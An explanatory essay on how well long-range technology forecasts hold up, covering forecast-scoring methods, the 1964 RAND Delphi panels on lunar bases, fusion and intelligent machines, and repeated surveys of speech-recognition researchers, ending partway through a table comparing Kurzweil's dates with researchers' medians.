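# How well long-range technology forecasts hold up: lunar bases, video calls, speech and translation systems, and AI

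## What a dated forecast claims and how it is scored

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and techniques will exist, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. It grew into a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces, and to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began advising the Air Force a few years later. RAND developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own, over several rounds. In an early Delphi study from 1964, RAND asked experts which breakthroughs might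 come within fifty years. That period ended in 2014, so anyone can now compare such forecasts with what happened.

A dated forecast says that an event will happen in a given year or span of years. The forecast horizon is the time from the forecast to that date. The National Research Council calls horizons of up to five years short-term, five to ten years medium-term, and anything longer long-term, and it expects uncertainty to grow with the horizon. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) counted forecasts of ten years or more as long-range and looked for evidence of their accuracy in past forecasting exercises. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from these exercises, partly because the forecasts were hard to score. Some were worded too loosely to judge, some had no probabilities attached, and some had nothing to be compared with.

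### Whether, when and how sure

Suppose that in 1980 someone gives an 80% probability that a machine will do a certain task by 2000, and the machine arrives in 2006. A realisation rate is the share of forecast events that had happened by the time of scoring, so this forecast counts as a success today but would have counted as a failure in 2001. The realisation rate of a fixed list can never fall as the list ages. The forecast date was still six years too early, and one case cannot show whether 80% was the right probability.

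For that one needs many forecasts. Forecasters have good calibration if about 80% of the events they rate at 80% happen, about 30% of those they rate at 30%, and so on. This is a lower bar than it sounds. Someone who knows that three in ten events of some kind come true can say 30% every time and be perfectly calibrated, without telling anyone which three. The Brier score also rewards telling events apart. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied predictions on two public websites, describes it as the mean squared error of the probabilities:

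Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Old technology forecasts can rarely be scored this way. Muehlhauser found that forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, or did so only in words like "possibly". This matters because getting half of one's forecasts right is a poor record for someone who was 90% sure of each, but a fair one for someone who was 50% sure. A panel's median date, the year that half of its answers fall before and half after, does not provide the missing probability either. It summarizes the experts' differing answers, and each expert might have been certain of a different year.

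A dated forecast can be right that something will happen but wrong about when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting which events would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Scorers do not always separate the two. For Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel reviewed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. It judged fewer than half "good and timely", a standard that excludes both innovations that came too late and those that never came.

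The National Research Council's committee doubted that accuracy was the right standard. In its view, a forecast succeeds if the people who used it made better decisions than they would have without it. That standard seems reasonable for a planning office, but it is little help to someone who wants to know how far to trust a forecast's date.

### When it works and when people use it

A capability date is the year when a technology first works to a stated standard, and an adoption date is the year when it is in common use. The two can be decades apart. For example, a hypothetical magazine article from 1960 forecasts "laundry-folding machines by 1975". A laboratory demonstrates one in 1976, and ordinary households have them in 2005. The forecast is off by one year if 1975 is read as a capability date and by thirty if it is read as an adoption date, and the wording doesn't specify which was meant.

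Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026), a column on the economics of technology, gives digital music as a real example of this. MP3 compression had solved the engineering problem of making small files that sounded acceptable. Napster, an early file-sharing service, then showed that people wanted them. But there were no licensing agreements, no settled law and no workable way to pay. A lasting market came only with a later audio format that had more predictable licensing, Apple's iPod and iTunes, and eventually streaming subscriptions.

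The column's general explanation is that a new product has to get past purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and the habits of people who already have a way of doing the job. Designers rarely see much of this from the laboratory, so an engineer may be a good judge of a machine's capability date but have no special insight into its adoption date.

### Are distant forecasts worse?

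Which of two forecasts is more accurate can depend on how error is measured. For example, one forecast made in 1970 might predict an event for 1975 that happens in 1980, and another might predict an event for 2000 that happens in 2010. Absolute error, the number of years between the predicted and actual dates, is five years for the first forecast and ten for the second, so the first is more accurate. Relative error divides those years by the forecast horizon, which is the time from the forecast to the predicted date. The horizons are five and thirty years, so the relative errors are 100% and 33%, and the second forecast is more accurate. A scorer who accepts any error of up to five years would pass the first forecast and fail the second.

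The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who must have a factory ready cares about the error in years, while relative error is closer to a test of whether people can tell a five-year problem from a thirty-year one.

Large errors in short-range forecasts can also go in only one direction. An event forecast for five years from now can happen at most five years early, but it can happen fifty years late.

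Probability scores are also hard to compare across time horizons, because people ask different questions about the near and distant future. On PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions, Rethink Priorities found that Brier scores improved with longer horizons, from 0.162 for those under a year to 0.140 for those over five years. Yet long-range events there happened less often than the forecasters' probabilities implied. Rethink Priorities thinks the improvement is probably due to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Accuracy on any one question may well fall as the horizon lengthens, but the overall scores would still improve if the distant questions were easier on average. On Metaculus, which has stricter standards for writing questions, the scores of users' combined forecasts got slightly worse with longer horizons,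 from 0.151 to 0.169.

Muehlhauser points out that anyone can be right often by choosing easy questions, such as whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Forecasts should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as a poll of educated non-specialists or a straight-line extension of the existing trend. Random guessing can also be a baseline if the question has a fixed set of answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could compare political experts with chance because his questions had such a set, and a guess among three answers is right a third of the time. This doesn't work for a question like "In what year will this machine work?", which has no fixed set of answers.

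### Forecasts with no result yet

An open forecast is one whose event has not yet happened, so only its minimum error is known. Suppose a panel in 1970 expected ten inventions in 2000. By 2026 six have arrived, on average five years away from the forecast date, and four have not. Each of those four is already 26 years late, so the average error over all ten is at least (6 × 5 + 4 × 26) ÷ 10 = 13.4 years, and it will rise until the last one arrives. Leaving out the open forecasts makes the panel look more accurate than it was. It also hides which way the panel erred, because every omitted event was expected too soon.

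Forecasts that are not yet due create the opposite bias. If a panel in 1990 expected ten inventions in 2040, we can now measure the error only for those that arrived early. Scoring only those inventions makes the panel look far too cautious.

Many more forecasts drop out for other reasons. In 2012 the analyst Carie Mullins scored old technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). That is under half of the total, and there is no particular reason to think the forecasts that got a verdict resemble the rest.

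### Loose wording and judges who know the ending

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to verify at least 400 long-range forecasts. Some are easy to score, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Others are almost impossible to score. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but gave no figure for reliability. Another from that year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

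A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Mullins found two sources to check it against, but they gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Whoever scores a vague forecast has to choose among its possible readings, already knowing how things turned out. To a modern reader, "central data store" suggests the internet, so a forecast that uses the phrase can get credit for an invention the forecaster never imagined. Scoring can also happen decades after the forecast. Albright's panel scored Kahn and Wiener's book, which Coefficient Giving reports a biographer calling "the fundamental text" of futurology, about 35 years after it came out.

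One protection against hindsight is to fix the text and the scoring dates in advance. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) reproduced his tables with the original comments intact, added a column of updates, and said he would try to do the same every year for 32 years. He scores his own predictions, so hindsight can still influence the results, but he cannot drop a bad prediction unnoticed.

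Usually nobody keeps such a list. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who produced even the most prominent long-range studies never went back to check their forecasts, which also makes one wonder how hard the forecasters were trying. That leaves anecdotes, with writers who believe in long-range forecasting quoting a few prescient examples and sceptics quoting a few badly wrong ones. These anecdotes don't show how often forecasts come true, because nobody knows how many forecasts have been forgotten for each famous one.

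### Amara's law as a claim about dates

The best-known generalisation in this field is Amara's law, which is that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the law to 1978. Ridley is less sure, and reports in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. A similar remark was circulating by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted "a modern maxim" in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

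Later versions use different numbers of years. In 1996, Bill Gates contrasted two years with ten, according to the quotation site WIST (2023). Ridley writes in *How Innovation Works*, as quoted by Zender, that people expect too much of the first ten years and too little of the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. So ten years is the long run for Licklider and Gates but the short run for Ridley. Because the law doesn't specify where the short run ends, it can fit almost any history after the fact.

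Digitopoly gives a reason to expect forecasters to overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. Early on, they overlook the ordinary friction that slows adoption. Later, they miss how effects compound as thousands of firms experiment, copy one another and build on each other's products.

Amara's law can be tested against dated forecasts by subtracting the forecast year from the year the event happened, so that a positive result means the event came late. If the law holds for dates, results should be mostly positive at short horizons and mostly negative at long ones, with the change somewhere between (Ridley would put it near fifteen years). The law fails if events come late at every horizon, or if the direction of the error is unrelated to the horizon. Adoption dates make the fairer test because Amara was talking about effects. Even adoption dates can't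 test the whole law, because a consequence that nobody forecast has no date to score. Digitopoly argues, for example, that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025.

Careless scoring can produce Amara's pattern even where none exists. An event forecast for the near future can arrive many years late but only a few years early, which makes the average error lean late even if half the events come early. Distant forecasts that are not yet due can be scored only if the event came early. A sound test would therefore count early and late arrivals at each horizon instead of averaging the errors in years, leave out forecasts whose dates have not passed, and count a forecast as late if its date has passed and the event has not happened.

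Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. With all horizons combined, this even split could mean that forecasters had no bias, or that Amara's law holds and its opposite short-range and long-range errors cancelled out. Testing the law therefore requires separate figures for near and distant forecasts.

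## The 1964 RAND panels on translation machines, lunar bases and thinking computers

For RAND's 1964 Delphi study, Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, a RAND researcher, questioned six panels of experts over about a year, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives dates from about three years ahead to well over fifty. It also shows how widely the experts disagreed about many of those dates, so later readers can check the disagreement as well as the dates.

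RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Forty-two of them worked for RAND or advised it. Engineers (20) and physical scientists (17) were the largest groups, followed by 12 economists and smaller groups that included five writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke both took part. An average of 14.5 people per panel answered each round, and the respondents often changed between rounds. In the science panel, 47% of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires, and 8% answered all four.

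*How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi survey to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND tested how well groups of experts could predict. According to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), researchers on a little-known RAND project tried to combine the tips of horse-racing handicappers into a forecast better than any single handicapper's. Racing results came in within a day, so the researchers could see which ways of combining tips worked, but they could not check forecasts for the year 2000 this way. In a meeting of experts, the loudest speaker may win, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have given in front of their peers. RAND's anonymous questionnaires reduced both problems, and the organisers still passed on the experts' arguments between rounds.

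### One forecast through four rounds

Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel which inventions and discoveries were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They reduced the answers to a list of 49 items, including chemical control over heredity.

In the second round, each expert divided 100 percentage points among several future periods, according to how likely the item was to happen in each. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having happened. The median of those years was 1993. The quartile range, the span holding the middle half of a panel's answers, ran from 1982 to 2033.

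For the third round, the researchers told the panel that its members agreed the development would happen but disagreed about when. They also narrowed the wording to hereditary defects and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it. The median forecast moved to 2000, and the interquartile range shrank to 1989–2015.

In the fourth round, the panel saw the majority's date, 2000, alongside a minority's objection. The objectors thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which is out of reach in the womb, so someone would first have to learn to grow a foetus outside it. Gordon and Helmer also clarified that they were asking whether control would be feasible, not whether society would accept it. The median stayed at 2000, and the range narrowed again, to 1990–2010.

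This forecast held up well. In 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had given working immune systems to infants with an inherited immune deficiency by adding a correct gene to their own bone marrow cells. The objection was wrong because the treatment didn't require reaching an embryo.

Another item from the same panel shows how much a median date could move between rounds, which a reader who sees only the final date would miss. The first median for popular use of personality-control drugs was 2050. It fell to 2000 after Gordon and Helmer reworded the item, and to 1983 after they reworded it again. They guessed that the sharper wording had helped narrow the range of answers, but they were less sure why the median had moved. The panel's membership had also changed between rounds.

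### The forecast dates and what happened

Gordon and Helmer used the panels' medians to sketch the world of 1984. In their sketch, there is a permanent base on the Moon, and automatic translating machines help people communicate across borders. Astronauts have flown past Mars and Venus, and surgeons commonly implant artificial organs. The sketch for 2000 adds fusion power, regional weather control, a landing on Mars and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

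The report prints years for some items and shows others only as bars on a chart. The lists are in order of median date, so an item without a printed year falls between the nearest items that have one. For example, automated translators come after new ultra-light materials (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (1975). The table gives these ranges where the report has no printed year.

| Item | Median date in 1964 (quartile range where printed) | Outcome by late 2026 | Error |
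|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon landing and return | 1968 to 1970 | July 1969 | About right |
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1974 to 1979 | Lexis, a commercial service for searching legal texts by computer, opened in 1973 | A few years early |
| Automated language translators | 1971 to 1975 | Good enough for everyday use in the 2010s | Around 40 years late |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Forecasts improved gradually | No clear answer |
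| Permanent lunar base (10 men) | By 1984 | None | At least 42 years late |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No commercial power plant | At least 40 years late |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | 2020s | More than 30 years late |

How wrong the translation forecast was depends on how good the translations had to be, which the science panel didn't specify. A machine that produces rough text for a specialist to correct is much easier to build than one a traveller can rely on. The automation panel's version of the item required correct grammar, and its median forecast, between 1974 and 1979, was also decades too early.

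The weather item from the previous section gives no figure for reliability. Forecasts for tomorrow and for next week became dependable at different times, so a scorer could defend several dates for when the prediction came true.

The IQ item is more exact than most. The machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and Gordon and Helmer specified that "comprehends" referred only to this behaviour, which avoided the question of whether machines understand. The date assigned to this milestone still depends on the test chosen, because scores above 150 are hard to measure reliably even in people, but no reasonable choice brings it close to 1990.

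### Generous scoring and late arrivals

Later reviews by people connected with the study are more favorable than this table. In what he calls a cursory review, Gordon lists 13 forecasts he considers on target and five big misses, and the lunar base is on neither list. The 13 include automated translation, central data banks, organ transplants and X-ray lasers. The misses are fusion power, general immunization, limited weather control, a Mars landing, and a world population below six billion in 2000.

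Gordon's 13 successes all come from the first 19 of the science panel's 31 items, those with median dates up to 2000. He counts three of the other six as misses and doesn't mention the remaining three, which gives a rough realisation rate of at least 13 in 19, or 68%. The forecasts with earlier dates look better. He counts ten successes and no misses among the 11 items that the panel placed before fusion, and three of each among the eight from fusion onward.

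This is some evidence that the nearer forecasts were better, but it is weaker than it looks. Gordon's list gives no arrival dates, so translation counts as a success even though it arrived decades after its forecast date. The items with early dates have also had the most time since those dates to come true.

Gordon also makes some of the forecasts easier to fulfil. He changes the panel's "reliable weather forecasts" to "more reliable" ones, which almost any progress would satisfy. The panel had asked when people would widely use and accept drugs to change particular personality traits, but Gordon lists only "psychotropic drugs". He also counts oral contraception as a success. The panel did ask for something effective, simple and inexpensive, but oral contraceptives had already been on sale in the United States for four years, since 1960.

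RAND's own short retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), also credits the panels with predicting artificial organs, contraceptives and automated translators. Bauman attributes the forecast of gravity control to one panelist, but its median date in the original study was no later than 2100, so at least half of the answers gave that year or an earlier one. Bauman also attributes the breeding of intelligent animals for menial work to one expert, but that forecast had a median date of 2020. A fair score has to count both as the panel's central answers.

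Population is the one subject where change clearly came faster than forecast. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were just over six billion. It expected about eight billion in 2100, but Bauman notes that there were already 7.8 billion in 2020, some 80 years earlier. The panel had departed from trend extrapolation, which extends a measured rate of change into the future. Its whole quartile range lay below the curve that Gordon and Helmer drew by extending past growth. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic about population levelling off after another round or two of argument.

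### How precise the dates were

Gordon and Helmer found a simple pattern in the panels' disagreements. On average, the quartile range was about as wide as the distance to the median date, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. If the median date is x years away, the range therefore runs:

from x − x/3 = 2x/3 years away
to x + 2x/3 = 5x/3 years away

Their example is an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years after 1964. The range runs from two thirds of that time (24 years) to five thirds (60 years), or from 1988 to 2024. The panel's forecast for fusion power fits this pattern closely. Its median date of 1986 was 22 years away, which gives a range of about 1979 to 2001, and the panel's actual range was 1980 to 2000.

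The experts thus disagreed by more years about distant events, but by about the same amount relative to the forecast horizon. Their answers also spread further on the late side than the early side, which makes sense because delays have no upper limit.

None of this shows that the ranges were wide enough. A quartile range measures how much experts differ, and they can all be wrong. If each actual date were like another answer drawn from the panel, about half of the events would fall inside their ranges, a quarter would come earlier and a quarter later.

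Seven items have a printed range with a last year in it and an outcome that is fairly easy to judge. Two fell inside. One was the correction of hereditary defects, and the other was a global system of communication satellites, which the space panel expected in 1968 (1967–1970) and which was complete in 1969. The other five came after the range had ended or have still not come:

- fusion power (1980–2000)
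- the machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests (1984–2000)
- limited control of regional weather (1987–2000)
- general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases (1983–2000)
- the manufacture of rocket propellant on the Moon (1980–2020)

Seven items is a small sample, and most of them have printed dates only because Gordon and Helmer thought they might matter for weapons. Still, five were late and none came before its range began, which is far from a quarter early and a quarter late.

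Some items could hardly have failed this test because their upper quartile was "never". The range for commercial travel by ballistic rocket, for example, ran from 1985 to "never", so the outcome could fall outside it only if such travel began before 1985.

The study also allows a test of the experts' confidence, which is unusual for forecasts this old. In several questionnaires, Gordon and Helmer asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which each event had a 50% chance of happening and the year by which it had a 90% chance. For events with a 50% date no later than 2000, the 90% date was typically about 1.8 times as far away. An event with a 50% date of 1984, 20 years away, would have a 90% date of 2000, 36 years away.

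This ratio gives approximate 90% dates of 2004 for fusion, 2011 for the IQ machine, weather control and lunar propellant, and 2018 for general immunization. All five events missed these dates. With good calibration, about one event in ten should miss its 90% date; here, five of seven did. The experts knew that distant dates were uncertain, but they allowed far too little for that uncertainty. Because the ratio is an average, the real 90% dates may have been somewhat later, but fusion is already 22 years past its approximate date, and weather control and lunar propellant are 15 years past theirs.

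Six of the seven items were forecast at least 22 years ahead. If Amara's law is read as a claim about dates, distant events should mostly arrive early, but of these six, one came on time and five came late.

### A firm timetable for space

For events it expected within 15 years, however, the space panel's quartile ranges were very narrow. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the space specialists expected to keep. The range for the satellite communication system was only three years wide. The United States was already paying for a Moon landing, and the landing came when the panel expected it.

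The lunar base had no such programme, and no government ever decided to pay for one. The same experts, using the same method, were right about the landing and wrong by at least 42 years about the base. The landing had a nearer forecast date, but it also had a budget and a deadline, and these two cases can't show which explains the difference in accuracy.

Gordon and Helmer measured how money affected the weapons panel's forecasts by asking for two sets of dates, one assuming things went on as they were and the other assuming a crash programme. The panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait at least in half for more than half of the weapon systems. In the last round the experts had to give a single date, so they also had to guess whether a crash programme would happen. Precision, measured as the inverse of the quartile range, fell by 30%. The space panel never had to separate engineering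 from funding in this way, so its date for a lunar base combined technical and political judgements.

Other people soon dropped the qualifications when they retold the forecast. Time's *The Futurists* reported in 1966 that 82 scientists had agreed there would be a permanent lunar base long before 2000. But all six panels together had 82 members, including the economists and writers. The space panel returned about 15 questionnaires a round, and its median date was the year by which a typical member gave the base an even chance.

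A year later, Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, told a conference in Tokyo that a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000 was "virtually certain". This roughly matched the panels' forecast, since a 50% date of 1984 implies a 90% date of about 2000. He gave the same rating to automated translation, portable video telephones and the near disappearance of cash. He rated fusion power at a competitive price only "very probable", along with highly intelligent machines that would work with scientists as collaborators. Forecasts called "virtually certain" should rarely fail. Some of his did come true, such as a world population above five billion, but those for the Moon colony, portable video telephones and the near disappearance of cash did not.

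### Agreement is not accuracy

The Delphi survey brought the experts' answers closer together. Where Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the final quartile range was typically five eighths as wide as the first. The science panel narrowed its ranges most, to 60% of their original width, and the automation panel least, to 73%.

The IQ machine shows why this can mislead. The item was originally "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", a far more demanding event than passing a test, and the upper quartile of the first answers was "never". The science panel, on a nearly identical item, agreed that it would not happen for decades, if ever. Gordon and Helmer then replaced the item with the question about IQ tests, and the automation panel gave a median of 1995 and a range of 1985 to 2025. In the last round, after Gordon and Helmer had explained what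 they meant by "comprehends", the median was 1990 and the range was 1984 to 2000.

Another round of questions brought the panel closer to agreement, narrowing the range from 40 years to 16, but it made the forecast worse. The wider range extended to the period when language models began to answer such tests, while the narrower one ended more than twenty years before then.

Disagreement among the experts is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. One respondent remarked that people with identical views on technology could give answers at opposite ends of a range because they had understood the question differently. Clearer wording would then narrow the range without anyone learning more about the future. Seeing the group's answer can also narrow it, if people move towards the middle to avoid standing out. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method, though anonymous, still put social pressure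 on the experts, but less than a meeting would.

*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports on a follow-up to a different Delphi survey, from 1969. Contributors to that survey reviewed their own forecasts in the light of what had happened since. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### What Gordon and Helmer thought was wrong with it

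Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, and they published a long list of the study's faults. The two months between rounds were too long, and too many panelists joined or left partway through. Many of the questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. Gordon and Helmer had also sometimes asked for the exact date of something that was bound to happen gradually, which makes several of the items hard to score now.

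Gordon and Helmer also doubted that every respondent was competent on every question. Each panel covered a wide field, and volunteers from other panels had added their answers, so the guesses of less informed people diluted those of specialists. One respondent said he would rather have the opinion of a single expert. Gordon and Helmer preferred to fix this by having respondents rate their own competence on each question, but had not worked out how to compare one person's rating with another's.

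Another complaint was that medians and quartile ranges favour the majority, even though an outlying date may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer thought this unfair to the method, in which dissenters are asked to explain themselves. They thought it partly fair to the way they had used the method, because they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and given the panels a chance to criticise those reasons.

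The panels also dropped some items. The second questionnaire on automation included pocket-sized high-speed computers and a permanent telephone number for each person, but neither is among the 25 items on the panel's final chart. Anyone who scores only the final list will miss two of the better ideas in the study, along with any bad ones that the panels dropped. Gordon and Helmer foresaw a larger omission. They wrote that a method that starts from present trends cannot be expected to find breakthroughs that nobody anticipates.

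A panelist objected that a forecast can change the thing it is about. If experts announce that the United States is about to lose the race to the Moon, Americans may work harder and win it. Gordon and Helmer argued that experts can still state a correct probability. Let f(x) be the probability that an event happens if the experts announce a probability of x. The experts need to find an x for which f(x) = x, so that the announcement is still correct after people have reacted to it.

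For example, suppose that when experts announce a probability of x, the event's actual probability becomes f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x, so the event becomes less likely the more likely people think it is. If the experts announce 60%, the probability is 50%, and if they announce 40%, it is 60%, so both forecasts are wrong. But if they announce about 53%, the probability is also about 53%. As long as f has no sudden jumps, there is always at least one forecast that matches the resulting probability.

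This answers the logical problem but leaves a practical one, which Gordon and Helmer acknowledged. A respondent who expects the forecast to influence events may give the answer that would do the most good instead of the one that seems most likely. A space specialist who wants a lunar base has a reason to name an encouragingly early date. Anonymity doesn't remove that reason, because the influence comes from the group's published answer.

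In September 1969 Gordon and his colleague Robert Ament produced a new set of forecasts, which the Institute for the Future (IFTF) lists in its archive. In 1970 Ament published a comparison of Delphi studies from 1964 and 1969. After five years, only the earliest 1964 dates, such as that of the Moon landing, could be checked against events. For the rest, repeating a study can reveal slippage, which means that a predicted date moves further into the future as time passes. If experts in 1964 expected fusion power in 1986 and experts in 1969 expected it in 1991, for example, it would still be 22 years away after five years of research.

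## Surveys that asked experts the same questions again

In 1997 the speech researcher Roger Moore gave attendees at a workshop on automatic speech recognition twelve statements about the future of their field and asked them to write the year each would become true, or an X for "never". The workshop drew leading researchers, and 81 of the 180 attendees answered. They had some reason for hope, because that April the company Dragon had surprised the market with the first commercial program for dictating continuous speech. Yet the answers were so discouraging that the attendees agreed not to publish them, because they feared how funding agencies would react.

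By 2003 attendees felt safer about going public. Moore put the same statements to that year's workshop, and Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, reported both sets of answers. Three more surveys followed at six-year intervals. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give these combined results for the twelve statements:

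| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Overall median date | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" answers | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median date moved 18 years into the future. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded from the first three surveys that the future seemed no nearer than before. It is useful to express slippage as a rate:

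slippage rate = (later median date − earlier median date) ÷ years between the surveys

At a rate of 0, the predicted date doesn't change, so the event gets a year closer every year. At a rate of 1, the event stays the same distance away, and above 1 it gets further away. The rate was 1.7 between the first two surveys and 1.3 between the next two. It then fell to −0.5, as the median date moved earlier for the first time, and rose to 0.8 between 2015 and 2021. Over the full 24 years the rate was also 0.8, so the event in a typical statement came only four years closer.

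These rates are rough, partly because people like round numbers. Answers bunched at 2050 in each of the first four surveys, and when answers cluster on round years, the median tends to jump by five or ten years at a time. Moore compared the full distributions of answers from 1997 and 2003 and found a shift of about six years over the six years between surveys, a rate of 1. The most common answers in both surveys were about ten years away. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", and added that this had been valid for 25 years and would stay valid for another 25.

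The 2021 figures are the least reliable. Only 21 people answered, although attendance was large, and 62% of them gave their names, compared with 4% in 2003. People who answer a survey that most of their colleagues ignore may be unusually hopeful about the field, and with so few responses, a few different answers could move the median by years. Moore and Marxer warn that some of the figures may have little statistical significance. Their detailed results also give the 1997 median for automatic television captions as +3 years, a misprint for +13, since the median was 2010.

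### Four statements followed to 2026

Most of the statements have no agreed date of arrival, so the last column here depends on how one reads them.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | About 2007, if unused software counts |
| A person can chat by phone with a machine for over ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 | Probably by 2025 |
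| Speech recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 | 2017 on one test, early 2020s for clear recordings |
| Translating telephones connect people who share no language | – | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 | 2014–15 in an internet calling program, 2024–25 on ordinary phones |

Respondents to the first survey expected dictation sooner than anything else on the list. None answered "never", and the latest year given was 2010. Six years later, the median answer was 2010, and 15% said "never". Microsoft then built dictation into Windows Vista, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, so most new PCs soon had it. If that counts as the forecast coming true, the first survey's date was about seven years too early, even though it was only three years ahead.

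In 2009 the respondents' median was still 2015, so they evidently had more than installed software in mind, although the statement doesn't mention use. At the 1997 workshop many people had been sure that most PCs would come with dictation, but they disagreed about how many owners would use it. At least one person in 2009 thought the statement had already been true in 2000.

The predicted date for a statement about telephone menus that accept speech slipped even more steadily. The median prediction was five years away in 1997 and 2003, six in 2009 and three in 2015. The 2021 survey was the first in which respondents said the statement was coming true that year.

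Forecasts for the ten-minute telephone chat went the other way. The median stayed at 2050 for three surveys, and about a third of respondents said "never". By 2021 the median was 2030 and nobody said "never", which Moore and Marxer attribute partly to large language models. In May 2018 Google had demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses in a natural voice. It raised worries about deception, though it could handle only narrow tasks such as bookings. Language models removed that limit, and by 2025 companies were using voice agents to take customers' calls, and anyone with a phone could hold an open-ended spoken conversation with ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Many listeners would still notice something odd within ten minutes, but the statement requires only that it be possible not to. If 2025 is about right, the median forecast in the first three surveys was about 25 years too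 late.

The 1997 survey gave the best forecast of when speech recognition would be as accurate as a human transcriber. Its median of 2020 looks about right, while the medians in later surveys differed from it by 10 to 15 years. According to the timeline in Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said in January 2016 that parity with humans would come within three years, and he announced it in August 2017. Microsoft had tested its system on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. By the early 2020s the best systems made about as few errors as people on clear recordings in widely spoken languages. They still did worse when speakers talked over one another, when the microphone was far away, or in languages with little training data. In 2021, four years after Microsoft's announcement, survey respondents put parity at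 2030. They may have been thinking of noisy meetings, and the survey statement didn't specify whether those counted.

In the 1997 survey, a near date proved too early, a date 23 years away was about right, and a date 53 years away was too late. This fits Amara's law, but the evidence is thin. The telephone chat wasn't due until 2050, so that forecast could be judged by now only if the chat came early. The subject also changed with the distance, since most of the near statements were about what people would buy and use, while those on the chat and the transcriber were about what a machine could do.

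### Kurzweil's dates beside the researchers'

Six of the eight statements that Moore added in 2003 came from books by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting rapid progress in computing. Speech researchers gave later dates than Kurzweil did for all six.

| Statement | Kurzweil's date | Researchers' median in 2003 | Researchers' median in 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text is created by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 | Not true |
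| Most routine business is with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 | Not true |
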